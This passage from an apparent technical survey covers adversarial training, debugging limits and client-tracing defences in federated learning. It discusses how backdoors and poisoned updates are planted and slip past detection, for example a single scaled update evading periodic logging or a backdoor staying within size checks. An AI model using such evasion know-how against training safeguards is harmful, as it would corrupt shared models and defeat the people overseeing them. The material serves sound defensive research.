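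This advantage disappears when the attacker's own model is federated, as a participant's copy would be. When federated and centrally trained ResNet50 models with 90% clean accuracy were attacked directly, both classified almost no CIFAR-10 attack images correctly.

### Federated adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

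$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the most damaging change $\delta$ to an input $x$ within a size limit $\epsilon$. The outer part adjusts the model so that its loss $L$ stays low even after that change. In federated adversarial training, each client does this with its own data, and the server averages the results as usual.

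Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, were the first to try adversarial training in federated learning. With 51 clients that all took part in every round, it worked almost as well as central training, with accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 of 35.6% compared with 38.6%. A more realistic test used handwritten characters from 3,500 users, three of whom trained in each round. Training failed to converge with the usual share of altered examples. It converged when the clients began with a small share and increased it later, but accuracy under attack reached only 33.7%, and clean accuracy was 72.3% instead of 82.6%.

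Xiong and colleagues used the method as a baseline for their own defence, which adds a filter trained to suppress the parts of a picture that attacks exploit. The ranges below cover two networks and four attacks.

| Dataset and split | No defence | Federated adversarial training | With the added filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, same mix on every client | under 1% | 78–84% | 80–85% |
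| CIFAR-10, non-IID | under 1% | 45–49% | 50–57% |
| SVHN, same mix on every client | under 1% | 43–60% | 46–64% |
| SVHN, non-IID | under 1% | 23–33% | 25–36% |

The filter helps a little, but how evenly the data is distributed across devices matters far more. Uneven (non-IID) data gave the undefended models no measurable protection and greatly weakened the defence.

The defence is also much weaker against a participant who has the defended model. When Kim and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model this way, it correctly classified 77% of an outsider's attack images but only 30% of a participant's. On the news articles, the participant still reduced accuracy to zero. When they also gave each client a somewhat different model, accuracy on the participant's images rose from 30% to 48%. The figures of around 80% that Xiong and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 therefore probably depend on the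 attacker's model being quite different from the victim's.

Clients also have to run the model extra times to generate the altered examples. In *Federated Robustness Propagation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021) put the total computation at three to ten times that of ordinary training. They proposed that only users with powerful devices do this training and pass the resulting robustness to the others through a small set of shared parameters. On images of digits, having 20% of users do it came within six percentage points of 62%, the best result when everyone took part.

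Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) later got less encouraging results in *FedProphet*, when they tried the same method with most devices lacking the resources for adversarial training. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, accuracy under attack was about 3% or less, compared with 20% when every device did the full training.

Memory is also a problem, because a model must be large to stay accurate on both ordinary and altered inputs. A device without enough memory must keep moving data in and out of slower storage. Tang and colleagues avoid this by splitting the network into seven parts and training them one after another. This cut the memory requirement by 80% and made training 1.9 to 10.8 times as fast. Accuracy under attack was 59% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than with the full method, but still no more than 20% on Caltech-256.

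*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains only a small set of parameters added to a large pre-trained model. On an image model with 292 million parameters, this reduced memory use from 11.4 to 3.3 gigabytes with no loss of accuracy under attack, though 3.3 gigabytes is still a lot for a phone. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain-computer interfaces, saves computation by generating its altered examples in a single step.

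Adversarial training gives limited protection even to a client with plenty of computing power. Kairouz and colleagues note that it typically helps only against the kinds of alteration used in training. It also needs many passes over the data, while a phone may contribute each example only a few times. Engineers who cannot inspect the data also have trouble deciding how large the alterations should be.

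Another defense is to hide part of the model from the device's owner. Queyrut and colleagues run the first layers' calculations in a secure area of the processor, so that an attacker cannot use them to work out how to alter an input. This area may hold as little as 30 megabytes, while the models to be protected often exceed 500 megabytes, so most of the model stays exposed. They acknowledge that the method does not stop attackers who work from a substitute model.

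### What filtering and rollback can do

Defences against poisoning look for suspicious updates, but an evasion attacker can send honest ones. As Kim and colleagues point out, the attacker can do all the work locally after training has ended, so neither the server nor the other clients can detect it during training. Expelling the client doesn't help, because a former participant can keep the model. Moving training from phones to its own servers, as Google has done, does not prevent this attack if the finished model still runs on the phone.

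Filtering can help indirectly by protecting adversarial training from sabotage. Zizzo and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with as many malicious clients as each filter was supposed to tolerate. For two of the filters, this was 24 of the 51 clients, far more than a large service is likely to face. With a filter that discards extreme values, the malicious clients cut accuracy on attacked inputs from 93% to 46%, but accuracy on clean inputs fell only from 99% to 94%. With another filter, which keeps a single typical update, the resulting model scored 82% on the standard attack test but 0.3% on a different one.

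Rolling back to a version from before the attack can remove a backdoor, but no earlier version is free of the weaknesses that evasion exploits, because ordinary training produces them. Retraining from scratch would not help much either. The outsider in the experiments by Kim and colleagues crafted examples on one model and used them against another, much as an attacker with an old copy would do after a retrained model replaced it. Accuracy fell to 2% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on the news articles.

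Replacing the model with an adversarially trained one would protect better against examples crafted on the old version. The outsider, who apparently crafted examples on an ordinary model, reduced the defended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only to 77%. But the server would have to send the new model to every client too, and a participant who attacked that copy could reduce accuracy to 30%.

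## Why faults cannot be diagnosed device by device

When a model trained in a data centre starts to produce bad results, engineers read through the training data, check the machines that processed it and run the suspicious step again. In federated learning, they can do none of this for an individual phone, whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary bug, though they can do some of it, slowly, when the participants are hospitals or banks.

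### The data stays out of sight

Avent and colleagues note that experienced engineers often look at samples of training data to find outliers, check labels or work out why a model got something wrong. In federated learning, they cannot see the examples or the labels. On phones, the labels usually come from what users do, such as tapping a suggestion, so an accidental tap on the wrong suggestion creates a wrong label that engineers cannot inspect.

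Even crude mistakes are hard to find in federated learning. Suppose a new version of an app inverts the pixels of every picture before training, or runs words together. In a data centre, an engineer would notice either fault after opening a few examples. Avent and colleagues list both as faults that the server cannot detect directly. Tools that trace a model's output back to the training examples behind it don't help, because they need to monitor training on every client, as *TraceFL* (2023) explains.

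Engineers have to test with substitutes for users' data and phones. Google's engineers, for example, could test a keyboard model on Wikipedia text, using simulated phones that ran the same code as real ones. Such tests can expose a bug in the code, but not a problem that depends on what particular people have typed.

The evidence may also be gone before anyone looks for it. Bonawitz and colleagues recommend that apps delete stored examples after a set time, and the training software clears its temporary files after reporting its results. Even a willing owner might be unable to show what their phone trained on last month.

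### Phones that nobody can open up

Avent and colleagues report that telemetry, the health information that devices send back, is limited and arrives late, and that engineers cannot physically access the devices. They add that privacy concerns restrict what a company may log, who may read the logs and how long it may keep them. According to *FedDebug* (2023), the usual method of pausing a program to examine it also works badly, because a pause would stop training on all clients and could lose data on some of them.

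A fault may also appear only with a certain combination of phone model, operating system, training software and machine-learning model. Two hundred phone models, ten versions of Android and ten versions of the training software would make 20,000 combinations for a single machine-learning model. Some phones in Google's 2019 system ran software many months older than a new training plan required. About once every three months, a software change broke compatibility in a way Google could fix by rewriting the plan for older phones. Slightly less often, a change required a complicated workaround. Google tested each plan on every software version the plan was meant to support, but it ran these tests on emulated phones.

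Adding a new measurement can require a software release. Google's engineers could send out several new training plans a day, but a plan can use only the functions already installed on the phone. Avent and colleagues say a careful release takes weeks or months. A one-round attack would be long over by then. Diagnostic work must also stay within the battery, memory and bandwidth limits that apply to training, because users are not supposed to notice the training or the diagnostics.

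Many faults have nothing to do with attackers. Saed, Alam and Roy (2026), in *Understanding Developer Pain Points in Federated Learning*, analysed 495 posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and 9,116 issues and proposed code changes from 92 public software projects. Developers persistently struggled with installation, incompatible versions, unstable training on non-IID data and incorrect accuracy measurements. Discussions within the projects tended to be about why something had gone wrong. The study covers only public projects, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur at Google or Apple, but it suggests that an engineer who sees a strange result should consider a version mismatch before an attack.

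### What Google's health logs catch and miss

Google's engineers relied on logs to find out what was happening on phones they did not control. Each phone in the 2019 system reported the state it was in when training started, how often and how long training ran, how much memory training used, any errors, and the phone's model and software versions. The logs contained no personally identifiable information. Google's software combined them into charts and alerted engineers when a figure differed substantially from its usual pattern.

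Phones also logged each step of a training session, which the system displayed as a string of symbols. The string `-v[]+*` means the phone checked in, downloaded its plan, started training, finished training, began to upload the result and then hit an error, which suggests a network problem. The string `-v[*` means the error came just after training started, which suggests a model problem. Engineers could distinguish the two by counting strings, without examining any phone. In one group of phones, 75% of about 1.5 million sessions ended in a successful upload, and 2% stopped partway through training, for example because someone had started using the phone.

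Bonawitz and colleagues report that the logs repeatedly helped them find faults and confirm the fixes. In one case, phones were training when they shouldn't have been. In another, far more phones were dropping out of rounds than expected.

These are functional failures, in which the software doesn't run as intended. A backdoor need not cause any, even if someone plants it by typing the same slogan thousands of times. Their phone still checks in, trains and uploads its update, and the log records a success. Running time, memory use and error counts can all be normal, because none of them measures what the phone learned. This is an inference from the list of logged quantities, not an experimental result.

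Phones could also report measures of the model's quality, but the server stored only summaries for the round, such as the mean. Suppose 299 phones report a loss of 4 and one reports 8. The mean rises from 4 to about 4.01, which nobody would notice. An attacker who controls the training software could also report a false loss of 4.

### Why a round cannot be repeated

The server has no list of the phones that took part in a round and no way to call them back. An engineer who suspects a particular round therefore cannot rerun it with the same phones, then with half of them, and keep halving the group until only the faulty one remains.

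An illustrative calculation shows how unlikely the same phones are to return by chance. Suppose a service has 10 million devices and selects 300 at random for each round. The probability that it selects a given device in a given round is

$$p = \frac{300}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.00003$$

The device can therefore expect one turn in about 33,000 rounds ($1/p$). At two and a half minutes per round, that would take 58 days of uninterrupted training. If training lasts 3,000 rounds, about 91% of devices never take part.

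Suppose the engineer reruns the round with a fresh selection of 300 devices. The expected number of devices that appear in both rounds is $300 \times p = 0.009$. More than 99% of the time, the second round won't include any device from the first.

In practice, phones do not all have the same chance of being selected. Daly and colleagues found that the older Google system was more likely to select phones that were often available, or available when few others were. Some phones therefore return sooner than the calculation suggests. In the Japanese keyboard run, 6.5 million phones received work at least once but never finished any, so they contributed nothing.

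Google also kept phones from returning too soon, because repeated contributions weaken the privacy guarantee. While training an English keyboard model, it let each phone contribute at most once every 144 hours. Over the first 5,000 rounds, any two contributions from the same phone were therefore at least 561 rounds apart. Even if the server could have recognised a phone, it would have had to wait six days to test it again.

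Saving updates would remove the need to call anyone back, but Google's 2019 system didn't save them. Storage cost was probably not the reason. The next-word model has 1.4 million parameters, so an uncompressed update is about 5.6 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. One update from each of the 1.5 million users would total roughly 8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that the system kept updates in memory because this is faster and leaves no stored record for attackers inside the data centre to steal.

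The missing record also limits what engineers can learn from the health logs. Each log entry includes the phone model, so engineers can check whether crashes are more common on a certain model. They cannot do the same for harmful updates, because the updates are anonymous and, with secure aggregation, visible only as a sum.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose the server could somehow test every device, and the test wrongly flagged only 0.1% of healthy ones. Among the 10 million devices in the same illustration, it would flag about 10,000 healthy ones. Suppose also that an attacker controls 1,000 devices, which is the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning, and that the test catches every one. The share of flagged devices that are really malicious is then

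$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 10{,}000} \approx 9\%$$

Ten out of eleven flagged devices would be innocent. If the attacker had only one device, it would be one among about 10,000 suspects.

A doctor can repeat an unreliable test to catch its errors, but repeating a test for unusual updates is likely to flag many of the same healthy devices again. Such a test tends to flag people with unusual data, such as someone who writes in a rare dialect, and that person's data will still be unusual the next time. If the errors were independent, a second test would clear all but about ten of the 10,000 healthy devices flagged the first time.

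A correct alarm doesn't identify the cause either. Avent and colleagues point out that a low-resolution camera or careless labelling can distort an update much as a mild attack would. If the data were in a data centre, an engineer could tell a poor camera from a poisoned dataset by looking at a few pictures.

False alarms do less harm if the server only leaves suspicious updates out of the average, since losing 0.1% of honest updates hardly affects training. But if the server keeps excluding updates from the same kinds of people, the model will serve them worse.

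### Moving the training to Google's servers

Google's newer system, in which phones upload encrypted data and servers do the training, removes several of these obstacles. Engineers no longer have to worry about a phone's battery running down mid-round or about thousands of combinations of phone and training software. Interruptions rarely prevent an upload, and the training program can reuse the same data as often as its schedule requires.

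Engineers still cannot use this data freely to investigate a fault, because only programs listed before the upload may process it. If they notice a problem later and write a new program to investigate it, that program presumably cannot read existing uploads. They would have to publish a new list of permitted programs and collect new data.

The system also restricts reruns. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds and saves its progress after each round. If it crashes in round 206, it may resume from a save made in rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. Rerunning earlier rounds would release a second version of the same results with different random noise, and someone could compare the two to learn more about the data. An engineer looking for a poisoned upload could not replay round 150, because that would allow the kind of comparison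 the rule prevents.

The keys that decrypt the uploads expire too, after 30 days in one of the paper's examples. The operator can currently see which uploads the program uses in each round, though not what they contain. Google is considering hiding which uploads are used as well, to strengthen the privacy guarantee.

### When the clients are hospitals or banks

Most of these numerical obstacles disappear when there are only a few clients. With twelve hospitals, a coordinator can repeat a round with the same hospitals, and a test with a 0.1% error rate should raise almost no false alarms. Avent and colleagues add that organisations can authenticate one another and agree on contractual penalties for misbehaviour. Client-by-client diagnosis is therefore most likely to be practical in this setting.

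Interviews that Kuo and colleagues conducted between May and September 2025 suggest that debugging federated learning systems remains difficult. Of the 21 people they interviewed, ten worked for companies or groups that provide federated learning platforms, seven were researchers and four came from organisations that own data. Interviewees said that debugging was particularly hard once a system was in use, because developers usually have restricted access to another organisation's computers. The problem was worst in projects without a platform provider. Two interviewees from health-care organisations also asked how far to trust results from other sites even when no error had appeared.

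One platform developer's team built software that automatically finds the other computers in the network, so that hospitals would have little to set up. Some hospital IT departments still refused to give the team administrator access. The developer expected that colleagues would have to visit at least some of the hospitals in person, which is slow and would be impossible with 10 million phones.

Organisations also prepare their data differently. One may call a field "address" while another calls it "location", and even sharing a description of the data may require a separate approval. Other differences are harder to spot. An oncology specialist mentioned that hospitals vary in how long technicians wait between injections of contrast dye before a CT scan. If one hospital sent an unusual update, someone there might suspect this timing, but the coordinator would have little reason to consider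 it.

Correcting a fault also takes time. An interviewee from the financial sector said that a company must approve each change to a model and keep monitoring it afterwards. In a federated project, several organisations may have to do this, and some are uneasy about outsiders changing how they handle their training data.

All the interviewees said their projects relied on legal contracts, and each project had a single trusted coordinator. Some thought extra protections such as differential privacy were unnecessary for their purposes. In those projects, the coordinator can presumably examine each organisation's update, which Google avoided doing with phones. The contracts give the other organisations a legal remedy after an attack, but do not prevent one.

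Kuo and colleagues asked about obstacles to adoption rather than attacks, and 21 interviews cannot show how common each problem is. Some interviewees had found partial solutions. One platform offered tools that detect silent errors, which produce wrong results without an error message. Two others provided test environments where developers can first run code on mock data. Diagnosis among organisations therefore seems slow and expensive but possible, provided that someone at each site cooperates. If the attacker works at a site, the coordinator may unknowingly ask the attacker for help.

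### Asking all the devices at once

Engineers can learn more by studying all the devices together. Federated analytics runs a calculation on each device's data and gives engineers only the combined result. Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, expected it to become very common because companies already collect software statistics widely, which raises similar privacy concerns.

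*Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's system, which was tested on nearly 100 million Android devices. An analyst writes a database query to run on the phones and specifies how to combine the answers, for example as the average time people spend on an app in each city. Each phone periodically downloads the list of current queries, and it can refuse to answer if the privacy settings are too weak or it has used up its daily allowance of computing resources. If it answers, it first checks which program is running in a trusted execution environment, then encrypts its answer and sends it there. The program adds up the answers, drops groups that are too small, adds noise if the phones haven't already done so, and releases a table. The analyst can have results within a day.

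This restores some of the diagnostic information lost through anonymity. For instance, an engineer could count training errors by phone model and software version and find that one version causes most of them. But the rule that removes small groups also hides rare faults, and it could hide a handful of malicious phones for the same reason.

Google's system can also answer questions about text. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model with 4 billion parameters sorts individual uploads into categories inside a trusted execution environment. Google used it to find out what people record with its Recorder app, and the analysts saw only noisy totals for each topic. An engineer who suspected that people were poisoning a keyboard model with a certain slogan could count it in a similar way, but would need to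 know the slogan first.

Follow-up questions are harder to ask than in ordinary debugging, where engineers use each answer to choose the next query. Google's system limits how many times it may use each upload, so further questions may need new data. Analysts must also limit how much one upload can affect a total, but they cannot look at the data to choose a sensible limit, so the system sets aside some uploads to estimate that limit.

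Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what the answers can reveal about one device. Under the usual definition, including a device's data can raise the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a very small allowance $\delta$:

$$P(\text{result with the device}) \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P(\text{result without it}) + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection. Suppose it is 1, so that the factor is about 2.7, and an engineer designs a query that should raise an alarm if one particular device holds poisoned data. If the alarm goes off 1% of the time without that device, it can go off only about 2.7% of the time with it. The engineer would miss the poisoned device more than 97% of the time, however clever the query. With five poisoned devices, the factor grows to $e^5$, or about 148, and the limit no longer rules out a reliable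 alarm. In practice, the noise may still hide a group that small. Federated analytics is therefore much better at finding a fault that thousands of phones share than at finding one bad phone. (Google's system applies the guarantee to each upload rather than each device, so a device that uploads often gets less protection.)

Avent and colleagues suggest applying the same principle to train a model that generates artificial examples resembling the data on the phones. If an app has been inverting its pictures, the artificial pictures should be inverted too, and an engineer can look at those freely. The researchers caution that such models need to become more faithful to the real data. With differential privacy, the generated examples would also be unlikely to include anything found on only a few phones, so they would probably not reveal a trigger planted by a small group of attackers.

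## Tracing a fault to a client from the server

Engineers who cannot inspect a client's phone or read its data may still be able to examine the models that clients send back. If the server keeps these models, engineers can replay past rounds, compare clients and identify the one whose training produced a particular error. This has worked well in experiments with a few dozen clients, but it requires the server to see each client's model, which secure aggregation prevents.

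### Replaying a round

*FedDebug* adapts the software debugger to federated learning. Normally, a programmer sets a breakpoint, where the program stops for inspection. FedDebug instead lets the live training continue and uses a recording of it. For each round, the server stores every client's model, the training settings, and the figures each client reported, such as loss and response time.

In the paper's example, hospitals jointly train a model to diagnose lung disease from X-rays. Several hospitals report a high loss, perhaps because inexperienced staff at one of them have mislabelled images. When training reaches the developer's breakpoint, FedDebug opens a simulated copy while the real training continues. In the copy, the developer can move back and forth between rounds, or step into one round and see how the global model changes as each hospital's model is added to the average. In this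 example, the trouble started in round 8. If the developer finds nothing wrong, FedDebug plays the recording forward until the copy catches up with the live training.

### Finding the odd one out

The developer now knows which round the fault occurred in, but not which hospital caused it. The developer has no labelled X-rays on which to test each hospital's model, so FedDebug runs the models on random noise and compares them with one another rather than with correct answers.

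It generates a pool of 1,000 random images of the right size. It keeps an image if at least five clients' models give it the same label and that exact set of clients has not agreed on an earlier image. By default, it stops once it has kept ten.

FedDebug then runs every client's model on each image and records which neurons are active (output above 0.003). The models all have the same architecture, so their neurons correspond. FedDebug leaves out one client at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models. It treats the group with the highest count as healthy and the client left out of that group as faulty.

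Suppose hospitals A, B and C all activate neurons 1, 2 and 3, while hospital D activates neurons 1 and 4. FedDebug picks D because the other three hospitals share three active neurons, whereas if any other hospital is left out, the remaining three share only neuron 1.

This procedure always labels some client as faulty, so it cannot confirm that a round had no faulty clients. To find several faulty clients, FedDebug removes the first one it finds and searches again, and the developer has to decide when to stop.

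### What the experiments covered

The researchers tested FedDebug in 68 configurations. In 36 of them, one client out of 10, 30 or 50 was faulty, and FedDebug identified it on all 3,600 test images. In the other 32, between two and seven clients out of 30 or 50 were faulty, and FedDebug's accuracy averaged 90.3%. Accuracy varied greatly between networks. It averaged 99.7% with DenseNet-121 but was only 50% to 80% with ResNet-50 when there were 50 clients.

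In a separate test with two faulty clients, accuracy fell to 75% when the number of clients reached 400. The test split one dataset among more and more clients, so accuracy may have fallen partly because each client had less data.

Recording the models added about 48% to the time the server needed to combine them. Training on the clients takes up most of a round, so the paper puts this overhead at 1.2% of a round's training time. That may be optimistic, because the paper also gives 1.2% as the combining step's lowest share. Finding a faulty client took 2.1% of a round's training time on average.

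These tests used crude faults, with all of each faulty client's labels wrong, because milder faults barely affected the global model. In a further test with ten clients, only 40% of the faulty client's labels were wrong. FedDebug still found the faulty client 58% of the time with one type of network and 87.5% with another, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

Backdoors are probably harder to find this way, because random images do not contain the trigger. The experiments did not include any.

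### Removing the client and retraining

FedDebug's "fix and replay" function removes the faulty client's contributions from the first affected round onwards. In the X-ray example, it rebuilds the global model from round 8 to the present and replaces the live model with the result. By default, it also bars the client from future rounds.

The paper does not fully explain how the rebuilding works. It acknowledges that clients may no longer have the data they used in earlier rounds, so they cannot always repeat their training. If FedDebug only averages the stored models again without the faulty one, some of the fault will remain, because every hospital's model in round 9 started from a global model that included the faulty contribution from round 8. The experiments measured how quickly and accurately FedDebug finds faulty clients, but not how well the repaired model works.

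### From one prediction back to a client

*TraceFL*, from the same research group, uses a method called neuron provenance to estimate how much each client contributed to a single prediction of the global model. A developer could use it to investigate a wrong diagnosis, or to reward the hospital whose data led to a correct one.

The tracing relies on the averaging rule. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Each weight in the global model is an average of the clients' weights, so the server can split the neuron's total into one part per client. Suppose two clients with equal amounts of data have weights of 0.3 and 0.9 for an input of 2. The global weight is 0.6, so the input adds 1.2 to the neuron's total. The first client accounts for 0.3 of this and the second for 0.9.

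Some neurons affect the prediction more than others. TraceFL therefore multiplies each client's part by the neuron's gradient, which measures how much the model's output $y$ changes when the neuron's output $z_n$ changes slightly. Client $k$'s contribution through neuron $n$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_n}\; p_k \sum_i w_k^i z^i$$

Here $p_k$ is the client's share of the training data, $z^i$ is the neuron's $i$-th input in the global model, and $w_k^i$ is the client's weight for that input. TraceFL adds up each client's contributions over all neurons, counting later layers more heavily, and converts the totals into shares that sum to 1. It identifies the client with the largest share as responsible.

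The researchers tested TraceFL on four networks, including an early GPT model with 117 million parameters, and on six image or text datasets. TraceFL identified the responsible client about 99% of the time across 30 settings. The test on correct predictions was lenient, because the researchers counted a success whenever the top-ranked client had training data with the predicted label. If several clients have such data, a random guess will often succeed too. Some tests had up to 1,000 clients, but TraceFL had to choose only among those that trained in a given round, usually ten.

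The test on wrong predictions was stricter. One of ten clients changed one label in its data, for example by marking cancer-associated tissue as fat. TraceFL found this client 99.3% of the time on average, while FedDebug, which works only on images, averaged 32%. The table shows the image results. A lower $\alpha$ means the mix of classes differs more from client to client.

| Images | FedDebug, $\alpha$ = 0.3 | FedDebug, $\alpha$ = 0.7 | FedDebug, $\alpha$ = 1.0 | TraceFL, all three |
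| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abdominal CT scans | 0% | 21.5% | 44.4% | 100% |
| Colon tissue | 0% | 54.7% | 68.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 20.0% | 11.3% | 22.0% | 100% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 14.0% | 86.0% | 36.0% | 100% |

On the most uneven medical data, FedDebug did worse than guessing. An honest hospital that mostly treats one condition can look more abnormal than a hospital with one wrong label. FedDebug's original tests missed this because the non-IID clients in those tests differed in how much data they had, but each had a random mix of classes. The new test also used a subtler fault than the one FedDebug was built for, so uneven data may not explain the whole drop.

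TraceFL took 3.7 seconds on average and FedDebug 1.1, a difference that hardly matters when a round takes minutes. More seriously, TraceFL divides responsibility only among the clients of a single round. If someone planted a backdoor 50 rounds ago, every current client has since received it with the global model, and the clients' own models probably contain it too. To find the culprit, an engineer would have to keep the old models and search round by round.

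TraceFL also handles only classification. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models that generate text. It traces each token, a word or part of a word, to the clients responsible for it, with an average accuracy of 98.62%. To limit computation, it concentrates on the later parts of the network.

### Tracing a backdoor after release

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, tested their tracing method on real backdoors. It starts after release, when someone has found an input that the model gets wrong because of an attack. During training, the server saves the global model and every client's update at intervals, by default every tenth round. The method then calculates how far each client's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer:

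$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)}$$

Here $x$ is the misclassified input, $y$ the attacker's label, $w_t$ the global model in saved round $t$, $\alpha_t$ the learning rate and $g_t^{(i)}$ the update from client $i$. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model gives $y$ a high probability. Its gradient $\nabla \ell$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. An update that moves the parameters the opposite way makes the attacker's label more likely and adds to the client's score.

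Honest clients can also get high scores. A client with many bird photographs pushes the model towards "bird", and so can look like an attacker who wants cars labelled as birds. The method therefore computes a second score, using a random image labelled "bird". The honest client also pushes this image towards "bird", but the attacker has little effect on it. The method groups clients by their two scores and flags those whose second score is low relative to the first.

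When 20% of clients were malicious, this method classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly across three attacks and five datasets, and wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of honest clients. It did not work on untargeted poisoning, where the misclassified inputs have nothing in common that would distinguish the attackers.

Jia and colleagues also tested the method against attackers who behaved honestly most of the time. When the attackers were active in only one round out of ten, the method wrongly flagged 12.5% of honest clients, but the attack success rate was below 12%. They conclude that attackers must choose between avoiding detection and succeeding.

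That conclusion may not hold for model replacement. The clients that attacked only occasionally in this test did not scale up their updates, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor with one scaled-up update. If the server saves only every tenth round, a one-round attack has a 90% chance of leaving no record. Jia and colleagues did not test such an attack, and at least 10% of the clients in their experiments were malicious.

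The records take up space in proportion to the size of the model, the number of saved rounds and the number of clients per round. For a small image model, 150 saved rounds with 100 clients took 15.2 gigabytes. If ten organisations each returned a complete 7-billion-parameter language model every round, at two bytes per parameter, 100 saved rounds would take 14 terabytes.

A large company can afford that much storage, so privacy is probably the bigger obstacle. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that someone who breaks into the server after training could get the saved updates. Google's 2019 system avoided this risk by storing no updates.

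### What secure aggregation hides

All of these methods need each client's model or update, but secure aggregation shows the server only their sum. Researchers have proposed several compromises, each of which gives up some privacy or some ability to trace faults.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from medical screening, where a laboratory can pool samples to find a few infected people with fewer tests. Suppose one pool contains clients 1, 2 and 4, and another contains clients 2, 3 and 5. If only the first pool's combined model performs badly, the faulty client is probably 1 or 4, because client 2 is also in the second pool.

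In their main experiments, the researchers divided 15 clients into eight overlapping pools of four. The server used secure aggregation to obtain one combined model per pool and tested each model on 100 labelled examples. It then calculated which clients were most likely to be malicious and excluded them. Because the pools overlap, a server could subtract one total from another to reveal the combined update of a smaller group. The researchers therefore chose pools for which no combination of totals isolates fewer than four clients, so each client's update is hidden among four instead of 15. Testing took place in only one round, and communication roughly doubled in that round.

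In one test, five of the 15 clients labelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the global model classified 38.4% of horses as deer. FedGT reduced this to 5.3%, while overall accuracy fell from 78.1% to 76.5%. In another test, clients had very different collections of skin images, and the attackers labelled melanomas as moles. FedGT reduced the share of melanomas classified as moles from 38.7% to 17.7%, but it also removed too many honest clients, and accuracy averaged over the classes fell from 60.3% to 54.9%. With a different rule for choosing which clients to exclude, this accuracy was 61.4% and the share of melanomas classified as moles was 22.7%.

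A backdoor would probably get past this test, because the server's 100 examples would not contain the trigger.

*SMTFL* (2025) also scores clients in small groups, then regroups them in later rounds to narrow down which ones are at fault. An honest client can score badly because of others in its group, so the method tolerates occasional bad scores. It needs the same clients to return repeatedly, which is realistic for hospitals but not for phones.

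*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a method that leaves secure aggregation intact. Before each training round, the selected clients test the current global model on their own data and report the loss. The server uses these reports to raise or lower the reputation of the clients that took part in the previous round. It cannot tell from one bad round which client was responsible, so this method also depends on the same clients taking part in later rounds. A backdoor would hardly change the reported losses, so it would hardly affect anyone's reputation.

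*VeilFL* (November 2026) addresses systems in which a client's update and identity are both hidden from the server. A cryptographic check confirms that each update is within a size limit without revealing its contents. The system can link a client's violations without identifying the client, and it reveals the client's identity only after a set number of violations, because a single one may be an accident. This could expose clients who repeatedly send greatly enlarged updates. But the check covers only an update's size, so a backdoor that stays within the limit would pass.

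Google's newer system might avoid this trade-off. A tracing program on the approved list could in principle examine individual contributions and show engineers only its conclusion, but none of these studies has tried this.

### Showing engineers what faulty data look like

Engineers can sometimes fix a fault without knowing which clients have it, by looking at artificial examples instead of users' data. Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, with generators they trained by federated learning.

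One experiment concerns a keyboard model that has a fixed list of words and marks all others as unknown. Suppose a bug joins the first two words of some sentences, so that "Good day to you" begins with the single word "Good day". The share of unknown words rises, so engineers can tell that something is wrong but not what is causing it.

The researchers simulated this bug in 10% of sentences written by 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow. They trained a small model on only the unknown words to generate similar ones. The model's most likely outputs were programming terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle" without the bug, but "i have" and "i am" with it. An engineer who saw spaces inside what should be single words would know where to look for the bug.

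In the second experiment, a banking app that reads handwritten cheques inverted the images on half the phones. The researchers trained one image generator on images from users for whom the app worked well and another on images from users for whom it worked badly. The generated characters were crude, but comparing the two sets made the inversion obvious.

This approach should work with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the sum of the updates to train the generators. The researchers also added differential privacy, but the guarantee was weak in the keyboard experiment. With $\varepsilon = 9.22$, one user's data could make a given result about 10,000 times as likely. The image simulation used only ten users per round and had no meaningful guarantee. The researchers calculated that $\varepsilon$ could fall to between 1.5 and 2.4 in an app with 2 million users and 1,000 participants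 per round.

Both bugs were widespread. Augenstein and colleagues say the generators need to improve before they can reveal bugs that affect only a small part of the data. The generators must also work with little tuning, because each extra training run uses up some of the privacy allowance.

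## Limiting and filtering updates before they are averaged

Tracing finds a malicious client after the attack. A server can also act before a harmful update reaches the global model, by changing how it combines updates. Some defences limit the size of each update and add noise. Others replace the average with a statistic that extreme values affect less, or discard updates that differ too much from the rest.

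### Clipping

Clipping limits the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its numbers. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write the rule as

$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_i\|/M)}$$

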